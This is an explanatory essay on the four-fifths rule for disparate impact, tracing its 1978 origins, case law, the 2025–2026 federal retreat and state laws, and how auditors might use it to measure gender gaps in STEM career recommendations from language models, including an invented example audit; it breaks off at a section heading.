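# The four-fifths rule as an audit flag for career recommendations by language models

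## What the four-fifths rule says and how it reached AI audits

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for spotting hiring practices that may discriminate. If an employer selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence against the practice and expect the employer to justify it.

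The agencies intended the rule for written tests and job applicants. Computer scientists later adopted the ratio as a check on algorithms, and it is now used well outside hiring, including in audits of career advice. People ask chatbots what they should study or what job would suit them, and the language model behind the chatbot (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) names a field. An auditor can count how often that field is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and compare the rates for men and women. If women get a STEM answer 79% as often as men do, whether that should prompt a closer audit, when 81% would not, depends partly on the original purpose of the 80% line.

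### Why the agencies needed a rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also lets employers use "any professionally developed ability test", provided that they do not design, intend or use it to discriminate. Some employers read this as permission to use any test written by a professional, regardless of its effect on minority applicants, as long as they did not intend to discriminate.

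The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued guidelines on testing in 1966, and the Department of Labor followed in 1968. The government's position was that a test that screened out a higher proportion of minority applicants was unlawful, regardless of the employer's intent, unless the employer could show that the test measured or predicted performance on the job. The Supreme Court announced the same principle in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress confirmed it a year later. This history comes from the notice announcing the final rules, the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

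Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as rejecting a woman because she is a woman. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. For example, an employer might give every applicant the same physical agility test, which far more women than men fail. The agencies that issued the 1978 guidelines used the term "adverse impact" for disparate impact, and the two terms are interchangeable.

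By the end of 1976 the federal government had two sets of testing guidelines, because the EEOC could not agree with the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission. The Carter administration pushed for a single position. More than 200 organizations and individuals submitted written comments on a December 1977 draft. On August 25, 1978, the four agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

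If a procedure had no adverse impact, the agencies generally left the employer alone. If it had one, the employer could change the procedure, drop it, or validate it, which meant showing through a proper study that it picked out people who could do the job. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that validation was technically complex and expensive, and that employers had strong reasons to avoid it. So the agencies needed a quick way to tell from ordinary personnel records which gaps were big enough to pursue.

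### Section 4(D) and its exceptions

The arithmetic begins with a selection rate, the number of people an employer selects from a group divided by the number from that group who applied. In an example that the EEOC used much later, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test, and 48 and 12 of them go through to the next round. The selection rates are 60% and 30%. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of a reference group gives the impact ratio:

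impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ reference group's selection rate

Here it is 30/60, or 0.5. The four-fifths rule uses the group with the highest rate as the reference group. That group need not be men, White applicants, or the largest group, and it can change from year to year.

Under Section 4(D) of the Guidelines, which the EEOC (1978) shares with the other three agencies, the agencies will "generally" regard a gap as evidence of adverse impact if this ratio is below four-fifths, and generally will not if it is above. The wording doesn't cover a ratio of exactly four-fifths. Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, gives an example in which an employer selects all 5,000 members of one group and 4,000 of the 5,000 members of a protected group. Thomas reads the resulting 80% as no disparate impact, even though all 1,000 people rejected are from the protected group.

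Both presumptions have exceptions, which take up more of section 4(D) than the ratio does. A gap smaller than the rule requires may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's own conduct has discouraged members of a group from applying. A gap that breaches the rule may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting program has made the pool of minority or female candidates unlike the usual one. Where the numbers indicate adverse impact but are too small to rely on, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the results of the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere. If an employer has failed to keep the required records and employs fewer members of a group than would be expected from the labor market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing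 data.

Two groups' selection rates will nearly always differ somewhat, even if an employer picks names at random. The gap is statistically significant if one at least that large would rarely arise by chance (conventionally, less than 5% of the time) when the true rates are equal. It is practically significant if it is large enough to matter. With enough data, a gap of half a percentage point can be statistically significant and still be trivial.

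Raghavan and Kim compare two firms to show why the impact ratio alone cannot settle the statistical point. Firm 1 hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and Firm 2 hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, well under the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But if Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still be 0.67, with men now having the lower hiring rate. Firm 2 cannot pass the rule with five hires, because the most even split it can make between two equal groups is three and two.

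A confidence interval quantifies the same difference. It is the range of values for the true ratio that are compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. The usual approximate formula gives a range of about 0.41 to 1.09 for Firm 1 and about 0.14 to 3.2 for Firm 2. The second range is so wide that the true ratio could heavily favor either men or women. Raghavan and Kim call the disparity clearly more meaningful at Firm 1. That is right as a comparison, but even Firm 1's range includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no gap. The firm's difference of ten percentage points among 200 applicants is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

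The exceptions about applicant pools deal with a different weakness, which is that a selection rate is a share of applicants, and people choose whether to apply. The agencies gave two examples in their 1978 notice. An employer that recruits widely may draw more candidates than usual, and the rule could then expose it unfairly to enforcement. An employer known among Black workers for discriminating may get few Black applicants because the rest assume that applying is futile. If the ratio looks healthy among those who do apply, the employer could escape scrutiny because its discrimination kept the others away. Anyone who computes such a ratio from people who asked a chatbot for career advice has the same problem, because those people chose to ask.

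Under the notice, employers also did not have to determine adverse impact for groups that made up less than 2% of the relevant labor force.

### Where 80% came from and what it was for

The four-fifths figure is older than the federal Guidelines. By Thomas's account, a panel of 32 professionals assembled by the State of California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, framed the 80% rule in 1971. California published guidelines containing it in October 1972, the first government document to apply such a rule to disparate impact. Thomas gives no source for this account and no reason for choosing 80% over 75% or 90%. When the federal agencies answered critics of the rule in 1978, they defended having a rule of thumb but gave no derivation of the four-fifths figure either.

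In the notice, the agencies called the rule a "practical device" for keeping the attention of enforcement staff on serious discrepancies, and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination. They took the same practical approach to the "bottom line", the overall result of an employer's selection process. An employer might use a written test that unfairly screened out minority applicants, then hire enough of those who passed to balance its overall rates. Employee representatives objected that rights under the law belong to individuals, and that hiring some minority applicants does not excuse discrimination against others. The agencies left the legal question open. They said it made little sense to spend government time on an employer whose overall practices did not exclude people when there were so many whose practices did. The rejected applicant could still bring an individual complaint.

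Some employers and professionals wanted to replace the rule with a test of statistical significance. Some civil rights groups thought the rule permitted some unlawful discrimination, since an employer could select a group at 85% of the top rate without being flagged. The agencies rejected both positions. They defended the rule against the first criticism mainly by arguing that most employers do not hire or promote enough people into most jobs for a significance test to be of much use. They added that people make many everyday decisions on information that would fail such a test, and that courts had found adverse impact without one.

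That reply does not apply well to language models. An auditor who writes the prompts and changes only a name or pronoun between them can run thousands of trials, and so need not face the shortage of data that made a bare ratio attractive in 1978. Data is still short when the auditor studies the recommendations real users received and some group has few users. The auditor then has the same problem as the agencies, along with the problem at Firm 2.

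### From enforcement device to fairness metric

According to Raghavan and Kim, federal efforts against systemic employment discrimination declined after the 1970s, and the ratio became less important to the agencies. Computer scientists later adopted the four-fifths rule because they needed a measure they could compute to test whether an algorithm was fair. The rule gave them a formula, a threshold and an apparent connection to the law.

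Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues (2015) made the translation explicit in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. They defined a data set as having disparate impact when

Pr(C = yes | X = 0) / Pr(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group and X = 0 the protected one. In words, the protected group's chance of a favorable decision is at most 80% of the majority's. They then asked whether a data set would allow an algorithm to produce such a gap even without seeing the protected characteristic. Their test was how well the remaining information predicts that characteristic, and they proposed ways of altering the data so that it no longer does.

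This mathematical definition is clean, but it changes the rule in several ways. It uses "disparate impact" to mean the ratio itself, whereas in law the term means a kind of discrimination for which the ratio is one piece of evidence. It drops the word "generally" and the exceptions for small numbers, significance and unusual applicant pools. The denominator is the majority group's selection rate instead of the highest group's rate. The definition also specifies how to treat a ratio of exactly four-fifths, and its answer is the opposite of Thomas's.

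Vendors' toolkits introduced the definition to people who had never read either document. IBM's AI Fairness 360, an open-source package from 2018, computes a metric called "disparate impact", and IBM's demonstration of the package treats values from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. The upper limit, 1 divided by 0.8, is needed because a fixed reference group can have the lower rate, which pushes the ratio above 1. Under section 4(D), the ratio cannot exceed 1. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify also reports a metric called "disparate impact".

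Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen argue in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022) that the field mistook one part of a body of law for the whole and built that mistake into its software. Raghavan and Kim describe three stages in the legal inquiry. First, a plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. A selection ratio is relevant only to the first stage, and even there courts have generally declined to make four-fifths the test. A toolkit that marks a ratio of 0.83 as fair therefore does not establish that the practice is lawful.

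This is a good objection to using 0.8 to certify a system. It has less force against using the ratio to decide where to look next, which is roughly what the agencies wanted it for. Raghavan and Kim call the rule crude even for choosing what to examine, because it will often flag practices that need no closer look and miss others that do. They also worry about developers using such a ratio as a target while they build a model. The 1978 agencies applied theirs to decisions an employer had already made. A developer who adjusts a model until the ratio reads 0.81 will no longer trigger the flag, but may have changed little else about the model.

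The EEOC itself brought the rule to AI on May 18, 2023, in a technical assistance document, *Select Issues* (also listed as *Title VII and AI*), which it has since withdrawn. The agency considered an algorithmic tool a selection procedure when an employer used it to make or inform decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. It said employers could check such a tool for adverse impact much as they would check a written test. This also applied to combinations of characteristics, such as Asian women, and often to tools built by an outside vendor.

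The EEOC was cautious about the four-fifths rule, describing it as "merely a rule of thumb" that could support an initial inference and prompt an employer to find out more about the procedure. It warned that smaller differences might indicate adverse impact where a procedure makes a large number of selections. A popular chatbot would fit that description if its recommendations counted as selections. The Guidelines behind the rule are in doubt because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.

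### An invented audit

The following example is invented, and its counts are used throughout. A company runs an assistant that gives career advice. For each user who asked for advice, an auditor records whether the first career the assistant recommended was in STEM. A group's STEM recommendation rate is the share of its users whose first recommendation was in STEM. This rate stands in for the selection rate, although nobody has applied for anything and the assistant has no fixed number of places to fill.

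| Group | Users | First recommendation is STEM | STEM recommendation rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,200 | 504 | 42% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,150 | 391 | 34% | 0.81 |
| Nonbinary users | 24 | 7 | 29% | 0.69 |

Men have the highest rate, so they are the reference group. The ratio for women is 34/42, or 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. The ratio for nonbinary users is 0.69, well below it. An auditor who applies only the four-fifths rule flags the gap for nonbinary users but not the gap for women. A flag triggers closer investigation and does not by itself show discrimination.

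The order is reversed in numbers of people. At the men's rate, 483 of the women would have received a STEM recommendation, 92 more than did. The same calculation for nonbinary users gives about 10 people instead of 7. If the assistant had recommended STEM to two more of them, their ratio would have been 0.89 and the auditor would have had nothing to flag. Nonbinary users also make up only 1% of the users in the audit, and in 1978 the agencies did not ask for a determination on groups below 2% of the relevant labor force.

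It may be correct to flag the nonbinary users' rate and not the women's. The low rate among 24 nonbinary users may be the first sign of a real difference, and the gap of eight percentage points between men and women may have an innocent explanation in what they asked for. But the exceptions in section 4(D) allow the opposite result in both cases. The women's gap could still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and the nonbinary users' gap could be discounted because it rests on so few people.

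## Whether the rule has legal force over career advice

The ratios in the invented audit, 0.81 for women and 0.69 for nonbinary users, do not alone determine whether the company broke the law. Even when an employer is choosing among applicants, US courts treat the four-fifths rule as a rough guide, and they have ruled for plaintiffs whose ratios passed it and against plaintiffs whose ratios failed it. The company in the audit is not choosing among applicants, and employment law covers career advice only in some settings, mostly where an employer or employment agency gives it. A different law applies when a school gives the advice.

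### How courts treat the ratio

Title VII has had an explicit disparate impact provision since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but the provision sets no four-fifths threshold or other ratio. The plaintiff must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". The employer can then try to justify the practice, and the final stage concerns possible alternatives.

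Plaintiffs can lose, however large the gap between groups, if they don't identify the particular employment practice that caused it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the workers had to show which hiring practice had produced the difference. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, Congress overrode the Court's ruling on who must prove business justification but left this requirement in place. With a hiring tool built on a language model, the practice could be the model itself, the vendor's instructions to it, or a filter on its answers. The 1991 Act lets a plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis, which may well be true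 of such a tool.

The Supreme Court commented on the four-fifths rule in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had applied for four promotions and lost each to a white colleague. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgment. The Court held that a disparate impact claim could challenge such subjective decisions as well as written tests. In a part of the opinion that only four justices joined, Justice O'Connor noted that critics had attacked the four-fifths rule on technical grounds and that it had given courts only a rule of thumb. She wanted courts to decide case by case whether a gap was substantial enough to suggest that the practice had caused it, and she declined to set a threshold for statistical significance.

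Appeals courts have since let cases go ahead on ratios well above 0.8. The Boston police department tested its officers' hair for cocaine, and over eight years about 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, against 0.3% of white officers'. The ratio of the pass rates was therefore about 0.99. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the federal appeals court for New England nonetheless found that the officers had met their burden at the first stage, because the gap was statistically significant. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider the department's justification. In *Stagi v. Amtrak* (2010), women challenged a rule that unionized employees must spend a year in their current job before moving into management. The trial judge had ruled for Amtrak, partly because the gap did not breach the four-fifths rule. The appeals court in Philadelphia revived the case and wrote that the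 rule had not been particularly persuasive as a precondition for such claims. That opinion does not bind later panels of the same court.

A ratio below 0.8 does not guarantee that a plaintiff will win. In *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), the First Circuit refused to rely on the four-fifths rule because few Black applicants had taken the test, and looked for statistical significance instead.

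These rulings are closer to section 4(D) with its exceptions than to the bare ratio that software toolkits report. They also suggest that a ratio like the 0.81 for women would give an employer little protection. Among 2,350 men and women, a gap of eight percentage points would very rarely arise by chance, and a court that followed *Jones* could accept it as the start of a case. The 0.69 for nonbinary users is based on 24 people and would probably face the small-sample objection in *Fudge*.

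### The federal retreat since 2025

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in *ED Removes Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026, from AASA, the school superintendents' association). Its stated objection was that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ (quoted in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The order's direct effect was on federal agencies, because a president can tell them what to enforce but cannot repeal a statute.

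In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The department could do this because Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, so the liability rested only on regulations. Removing it from employment law would be legally harder because it is written into the statute, Title VII.

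In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked for the opinion. The Office's main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that is liable for unequal results has a reason to adjust those results by race. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven had outscored others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that the city had itself discriminated by doing so.

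The Office did not declare the statute void. It proposed to read it as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, with three limits that it considers essential:

- An employer's justification need only show that the practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
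- The plaintiff must show that the specific practice caused the gap, both when filing the case and later when proving it.
- The plaintiff must identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking cost and other burdens into account.

None of these limits concerns the size of the gap, so the Office has not replaced 0.8 with another number. But even a ratio of 0.5 would carry little legal weight if the employer had a reasonable purpose and nobody could identify an equally good alternative. The causation requirement is the most relevant to career advice. If men and women ask an assistant for different things, a gap in its answers may come from what they asked. An auditor can test for this with a persona audit, which changes only a name or pronoun between prompts. This gives much better evidence of cause than a usage audit, which counts the recommendations that real users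 received.

The Office also objects to comparing results by group. The 1978 Guidelines require validation only where a procedure has an adverse impact, but an employer often cannot know whether it does without first making that comparison. The Office argues that the Guidelines therefore inject racial considerations into the evaluation of nearly all employment practices.

This is a fair description of what the Guidelines lead employers to do, and any audit of recommendations by group does the same thing, but it is a weak objection to auditing. The harm the Office describes comes after the measuring, when an employer under threat of liability changes people's results because of their race, and an auditor who only counts doesn't change anyone's results. Auditors also have to record who is a woman to find out whether a model gives women different answers, which would be a concern even on the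 Office's view of the law. The opinion accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

The objection is stronger against some ways of closing a gap than others. An employer that altered a tool's recommendations by sex until the ratio reached 0.8 could face a disparate treatment claim, and the 1991 Act forbids adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. Changing a flawed instruction for everyone carries much less legal risk, although the Office argues that even a neutral change is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

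Other agencies acted on the same reasoning that summer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual report in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. The agency argued that the requirement might promote discrimination instead of reducing it (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations in a rule that took effect on July 31. OPM succeeded the Civil Service Commission, one of the four agencies that adopted the Guidelines in 1978. OPM kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related. The law firm NT Lakis described the rule's practical effect on private employers as limited in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

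The EEOC also planned to rescind its own copy of the Guidelines. Its published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October the agency had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency appears not to have published the rescission by early December 2026. According to the EEOC's summary, the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

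A separate EEOC proposal might matter more to anyone who wants to compute an impact ratio. It would end the requirement that employers keep records for analyzing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Employers could still use the four-fifths rule if it were withdrawn, but neither they nor plaintiffs could calculate the ratio without those records.

### Why the retreat does not settle the law

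The disparate impact provision of Title VII remains in force, and only Congress can repeal it. The National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it whatever the EEOC withdraws. It adds that the Guidelines gave employers an accepted method of proving that a test was job-related, and without it they would still have to prove this in court. Judges may still find the Guidelines' technical standards persuasive because those standards reflect decades of work on test validation.

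The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. Judges could still adopt its reasoning, some of which has firm support. The Supreme Court has required proof of specific causation since *Wards Cove*, and in a 2015 housing case it warned that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions.

The Office's argument is weaker where it ties disparate impact so closely to intent. In *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established the doctrine, the Supreme Court wrote that a lack of discriminatory intent does not redeem a practice that operates as a built-in obstacle. The Office replies that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is true of the company, but the Court accepted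 the lower courts' finding of no discriminatory intent and still ruled against the employer. Until the Supreme Court revisits the question, an employer cannot safely assume that a large gap carries no legal risk merely because nobody intended it.

### State and city rules

Some states and cities have been adding duties while the federal government removes them. According to a July 2026 account in the National Law Review, a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools or enforce their own disparate impact standards.

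New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the law that uses the impact ratio most directly. An employer or employment agency that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before its use. The employer or agency must then publish a summary that includes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. As under the four-fifths rule, each group's selection rate is divided by that of the most selected group, though an auditor may leave out very small categories.

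The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied. A rejected candidate may still be able to use the published figure as a first piece of evidence for a suit under Title VII or the city's human rights law. This makes the ratio closer to a flag than to a legal standard, although the law does not require anyone to investigate a low figure.

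Local Law 144 would not apply to most career advice. The city's rules define a candidate for employment as someone who has applied for a specific position, and a person asking what to study or which field to enter has not done that.

An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 may reach further into career development. It bars employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect on decisions that include hiring, promotion, and selection for training or apprenticeship. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim, so employers there have a reason to run an audit even if no agency has asked for one.

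### Advice from an employer or employment agency

Suppose a language model recommends engineering to a man and office administration to a woman whose answers about skills and interests were the same as his. The legal duties that apply depend on who gave them access to the model.

Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs. It clearly applies when an employer uses the model to choose whom to promote. Its application is less certain when an employer offers the model to staff as a career adviser, because the model only makes suggestions. But Title VII also forbids employers to classify employees in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities, and the Guidelines treat selection for training as an employment decision if it leads to decisions such as promotion. If managers see the recommendations, or if technical training goes to those whom the model recommended,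 the advice starts to function as selection. Comparing the rates for men and women is then close to the use that the agencies intended in 1978.

The claim is much weaker if only the employee sees the answer and it affects nothing else. The Guidelines apply to procedures that employers use as a basis for employment decisions, and they expressly exclude recruitment practices. A chatbot on a company's careers page that suggests which openings to look at may therefore fall outside the Guidelines, even though it affects who applies. Title VII can still apply, because a company that steers women away from its technical jobs can be discriminating.

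The statute defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or finds workers opportunities to work for an employer. A service that sends users to particular vacancies could meet that definition, but one that only names a field, such as engineering, probably does not.

Vendors can also be liable through their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that job applicants could proceed against a maker of hiring software on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. She rejected their claim that the company was an employment agency. The agent theory depends on employers having delegated part of their decision to the vendor, and a company that advises individuals on their own behalf hasn't taken over any employer's decision.

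Unlike a gap between two groups of users, the example of the man and the woman points toward disparate treatment if the model changes its answer because of a pronoun. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement does not affect disparate-treatment claims. It is unsettled whether an employer that did not know its tool responded to pronouns has discriminated intentionally. An employer that learned this from a persona audit and kept using the tool would find it much harder to deny intent.

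### Advice from a school

Schools have a more specific duty under Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972, which bars sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money. Its regulations, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Sex in Education Programs or Activities*, include a section on counseling, 34 CFR 106.36. As reproduced in the legal database Chanrobles, the section bars schools from discriminating by sex in counseling or guidance. Schools also may not use counseling materials that "permit or require different treatment" of students by sex, except for separate materials that cover the same occupations and are essential to eliminate sex bias. They must have internal procedures to ensure that their materials do not discriminate.

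The drafters had printed interest tests in mind, but a career assistant that a school adopts for its students fits the phrase "testing or other materials for appraising or counseling students" well. An assistant that recommended engineering less often after a student mentioned being a girl would be hard to defend under the ban on different treatment.

The section also sets its own trigger for review. If a test or similar counseling tool leaves a course of study or classification with "a substantially disproportionate number of members of one sex", the school must make sure that the cause is not discrimination in the tool or in how staff apply it. Another paragraph, which the regulations site CustomsMobile reproduces, applies a similar duty to classes with a similar imbalance and to counselors.

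This regulation is a better legal model than the four-fifths rule for an audit of career recommendations. A school that finds a disproportion must look for a cause, but the disproportion does not itself create a presumption of discrimination. The regulation also covers guidance, where nobody is competing for a place. But it gives no figure for "substantially disproportionate", and it appears to concern the makeup of the resulting group, whereas the four-fifths rule compares rates. In the invented audit, women are 48% of users and receive 43% of the STEM recommendations. A school could reasonably consider that difference substantial or not. It could use 0.8 to make the decision consistent from year to year, but that threshold would be the school's own choice.

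The counseling section remains in force after the changes of 2026, but with less enforcement around it. On July 23 the Education Department withdrew separate 1979 guidelines on vocational education, which had also covered counseling. They had required 68 state agencies to conduct regular civil rights reviews of vocational programs. In *Rescinding Guidelines for Eliminating Discrimination and Denial of Services* (2026), the department objected that the guidelines presumed discrimination from unequal enrollment, which might instead reflect students' informed choices. It confirmed in the same notice that the Title IX regulations "remain fully in effect".

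A day later the department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) write in *Department of Education Ends Disparate Impact Enforcement Under Title VI* that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination, and they expect legal challenges. Sixty civil rights and education groups objected in a joint letter that discrimination is not always explicit and that courts had recognized the disparate impact standard for decades (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

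If a school's career assistant recommends STEM less often to girls, a federal regulation still requires the school to check why. But the department no longer treats the same disparity for Black students as a violation in itself, though it would still treat intentional discrimination as one.

A school may never face a federal inquiry over a disproportion between boys and girls either, given the policy in the 2025 executive order. Students probably cannot sue over the disproportion alone, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot enforce disparate impact regulations under Title VI, and courts usually read Title IX the same way. Students can sue over intentional discrimination, so a persona audit showing that a school's assistant responds to a student's sex would be more useful to them than a low impact ratio.

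### Advice from a general chatbot

When someone at home asks a general chatbot what job would suit them, neither law fits well. The company behind the chatbot does not employ the user, place them with an employer, or run an education program with federal money. Federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, and does not cover sex discrimination.

State public accommodation laws are a more plausible route, since many of them prohibit sex discrimination. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that apply disparate impact to public accommodations, employment and housing. But courts disagree about whether an online service is a place of public accommodation, and some states require proof of intent. California's Unruh Act, which covers businesses generally, usually requires it. A company would probably also argue that its chatbot's advice is protected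 speech. Consumer protection law could apply if the company had advertised its advice as unbiased and an audit showed otherwise, but the claim would be about the advertising and would not require any particular ratio.

One reason for the law to treat career advice more lightly than hiring is that a user can ignore the answer, ask again or ask someone else, whereas a rejected applicant has lost the job. But one popular chatbot may advise far more people than any employer interviews, and a user who gets a slightly different answer because of her name has no way of knowing it. Existing law was not written for small effects spread over so many people, and courts may not extend it to cover them.

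The company in the invented audit offers its assistant directly to users, so no federal rule clearly requires it to calculate the ratios of 0.81 and 0.69 or act on them. If a university licensed the same assistant for its careers office, Title IX would require the university to make sure the assistant did not discriminate by sex, and the university would still have to check even with a ratio of 0.81.

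## Deciding what counts as a STEM recommendation and whose to compare

The ratio of 0.81 for women in the invented audit depends on choices the auditor made before calculating it. The auditor counted only the first career in each answer, chose a definition of STEM to classify those careers, and compared real users instead of test prompts. Changing any of these choices could move the ratio below 0.8 even if the assistant stayed the same.

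### From a written answer to a count

An employer either selects an applicant or doesn't, but an assistant asked for career ideas usually writes a list with reasons and caveats. Raghavan and Kim argue that tests comparing selection rates do not extend naturally beyond yes-or-no decisions. If a tool gives candidates a score, someone has to choose a cut-off, and the groups' relative pass rates depend on that choice. An employer could choose a cut-off that evens out the rates even though the ranking strongly favors one group. Raghavan and Kim consider these tests altogether ill-suited to tools that write free text.

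In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues show how much the choice of cut-off can matter. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 or 5 counted, White applicants passed more often, and when a 3 or higher counted, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, so chance may explain some of the reversal, but an audit that reported only one cut-off would not have shown it.

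When the model answers with a list of careers, a counting rule replaces the cut-off. The auditor can count an answer as STEM if its first item is STEM, or if any item is. The auditor can also use the share of items that are STEM, either unweighted or with more weight on earlier items. Suppose answer A lists, in order, software developer, civil engineer, accountant, schoolteacher and sales manager, and answer B lists schoolteacher, accountant, software developer, civil engineer and data scientist.

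| Counting rule | Answer A | Answer B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item only | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Any STEM item | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Share of items | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Rank-weighted share | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The rule in the last row weights the first career 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then divides the weight of the STEM careers by the total weight. If every man received answer A and every woman answer B, two of the rules would flag the women's rate and one would show no gap. Under the share of items, the men's rate would be flagged instead, at 0.67 times the women's.

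The first-item rule is the closest to a selection, and it suits a user who acts on the top suggestion. It ignores the rest of the answer, and the order may mean little if the assistant presents the careers as equal options. The any-item rule also gives a yes or no, but a long list will nearly always include something from STEM, so the rule can miss large differences in emphasis. The two share rules use the whole answer but do not count people selected. The weights in the rank-weighted rule are also arbitrary, and changing them to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 raises the ratio in the example from 0.52 to 0.67. Under any of these rules, five careers in one answer are not five independent recommendations.

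For a comparison with the four-fifths rule, the first item is probably the best main measure, with the rank-weighted share as a check. The auditor should choose both before seeing any results. If the auditor keeps to the plan, this prevents anyone from picking a convenient cut-off.

The auditor also needs a rule for answers that name no career. Suppose an assistant recommends STEM to 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, but tells 20 of the other women only that the choice is personal. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75 if those 20 stay in the denominator and 0.94 if the auditor drops them. They should normally stay in, because they asked for a recommendation and did not receive a STEM one.

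An auditor can avoid much of this by prompting for a single career, perhaps from a fixed menu. The answers are then easy to count, but few users ask for career advice that way. A menu also introduces an order effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five current models rank job, loan and medical cases, being listed first raised a case by about a tenth of a place. That was at least comparable to any effect of the applicant's race or gender on the ranking. An auditor who uses a menu should therefore shuffle the options.

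Any rule for counting STEM recommendations leaves out how they are worded. An assistant might recommend engineering to a man with enthusiasm and to a woman with a warning about the workload, and each answer would count as one STEM recommendation. Raghavan and Kim's objection therefore still holds. An auditor can use the ratio to compare how often a model names a STEM career first, but has to read the answers to learn how the model describes those careers.

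### Which careers are STEM

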